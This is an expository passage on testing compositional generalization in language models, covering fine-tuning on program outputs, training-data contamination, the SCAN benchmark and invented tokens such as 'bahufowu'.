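The result suggests that during fine-tuning Llama 3 mostly learned what particular functions do, and improved much less at working out unfamiliar ones. Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence is the only cause, since the programs also differed in length, structure and the libraries they used. They assume that pretraining hadn't included practice at predicting program outputs, and they report the untuned model's score as a check. That score can't show whether the programs themselves were in the pretraining text.

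### What nobody outside can count

Outsiders can't check Jiang and colleagues' conditions for most large language models, because the conditions concern counts in the training data. Pruthi and colleagues point out that the contents of these training sets are largely unknown, so a high score may mean that the model composed the answer or that it had already seen the test item. SCAN has been public since 2018, as have papers that print its grammar.

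Kim and colleagues could verify that "bahufowu" was new only because T5's corpus is searchable. Adding new tokens to the vocabulary avoids the need to search, but the vectors for those tokens are untrained, which is a separate problem. Editing the corpus gives full control over the training data, but Misra and Mahowald's corpora were modest in size, and repeating their experiment with a large model would require retraining it for every construction removed.

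Even when the verb is invented, as in "bahufowu twice", a pretrained model has already read "twice" after many other verbs, so it may satisfy Condition 1 however few verbs the fine-tuning set contains. Testing Condition 1 in such a model would require inventing the function word too, with a meaning that no English word or programming operator already has.
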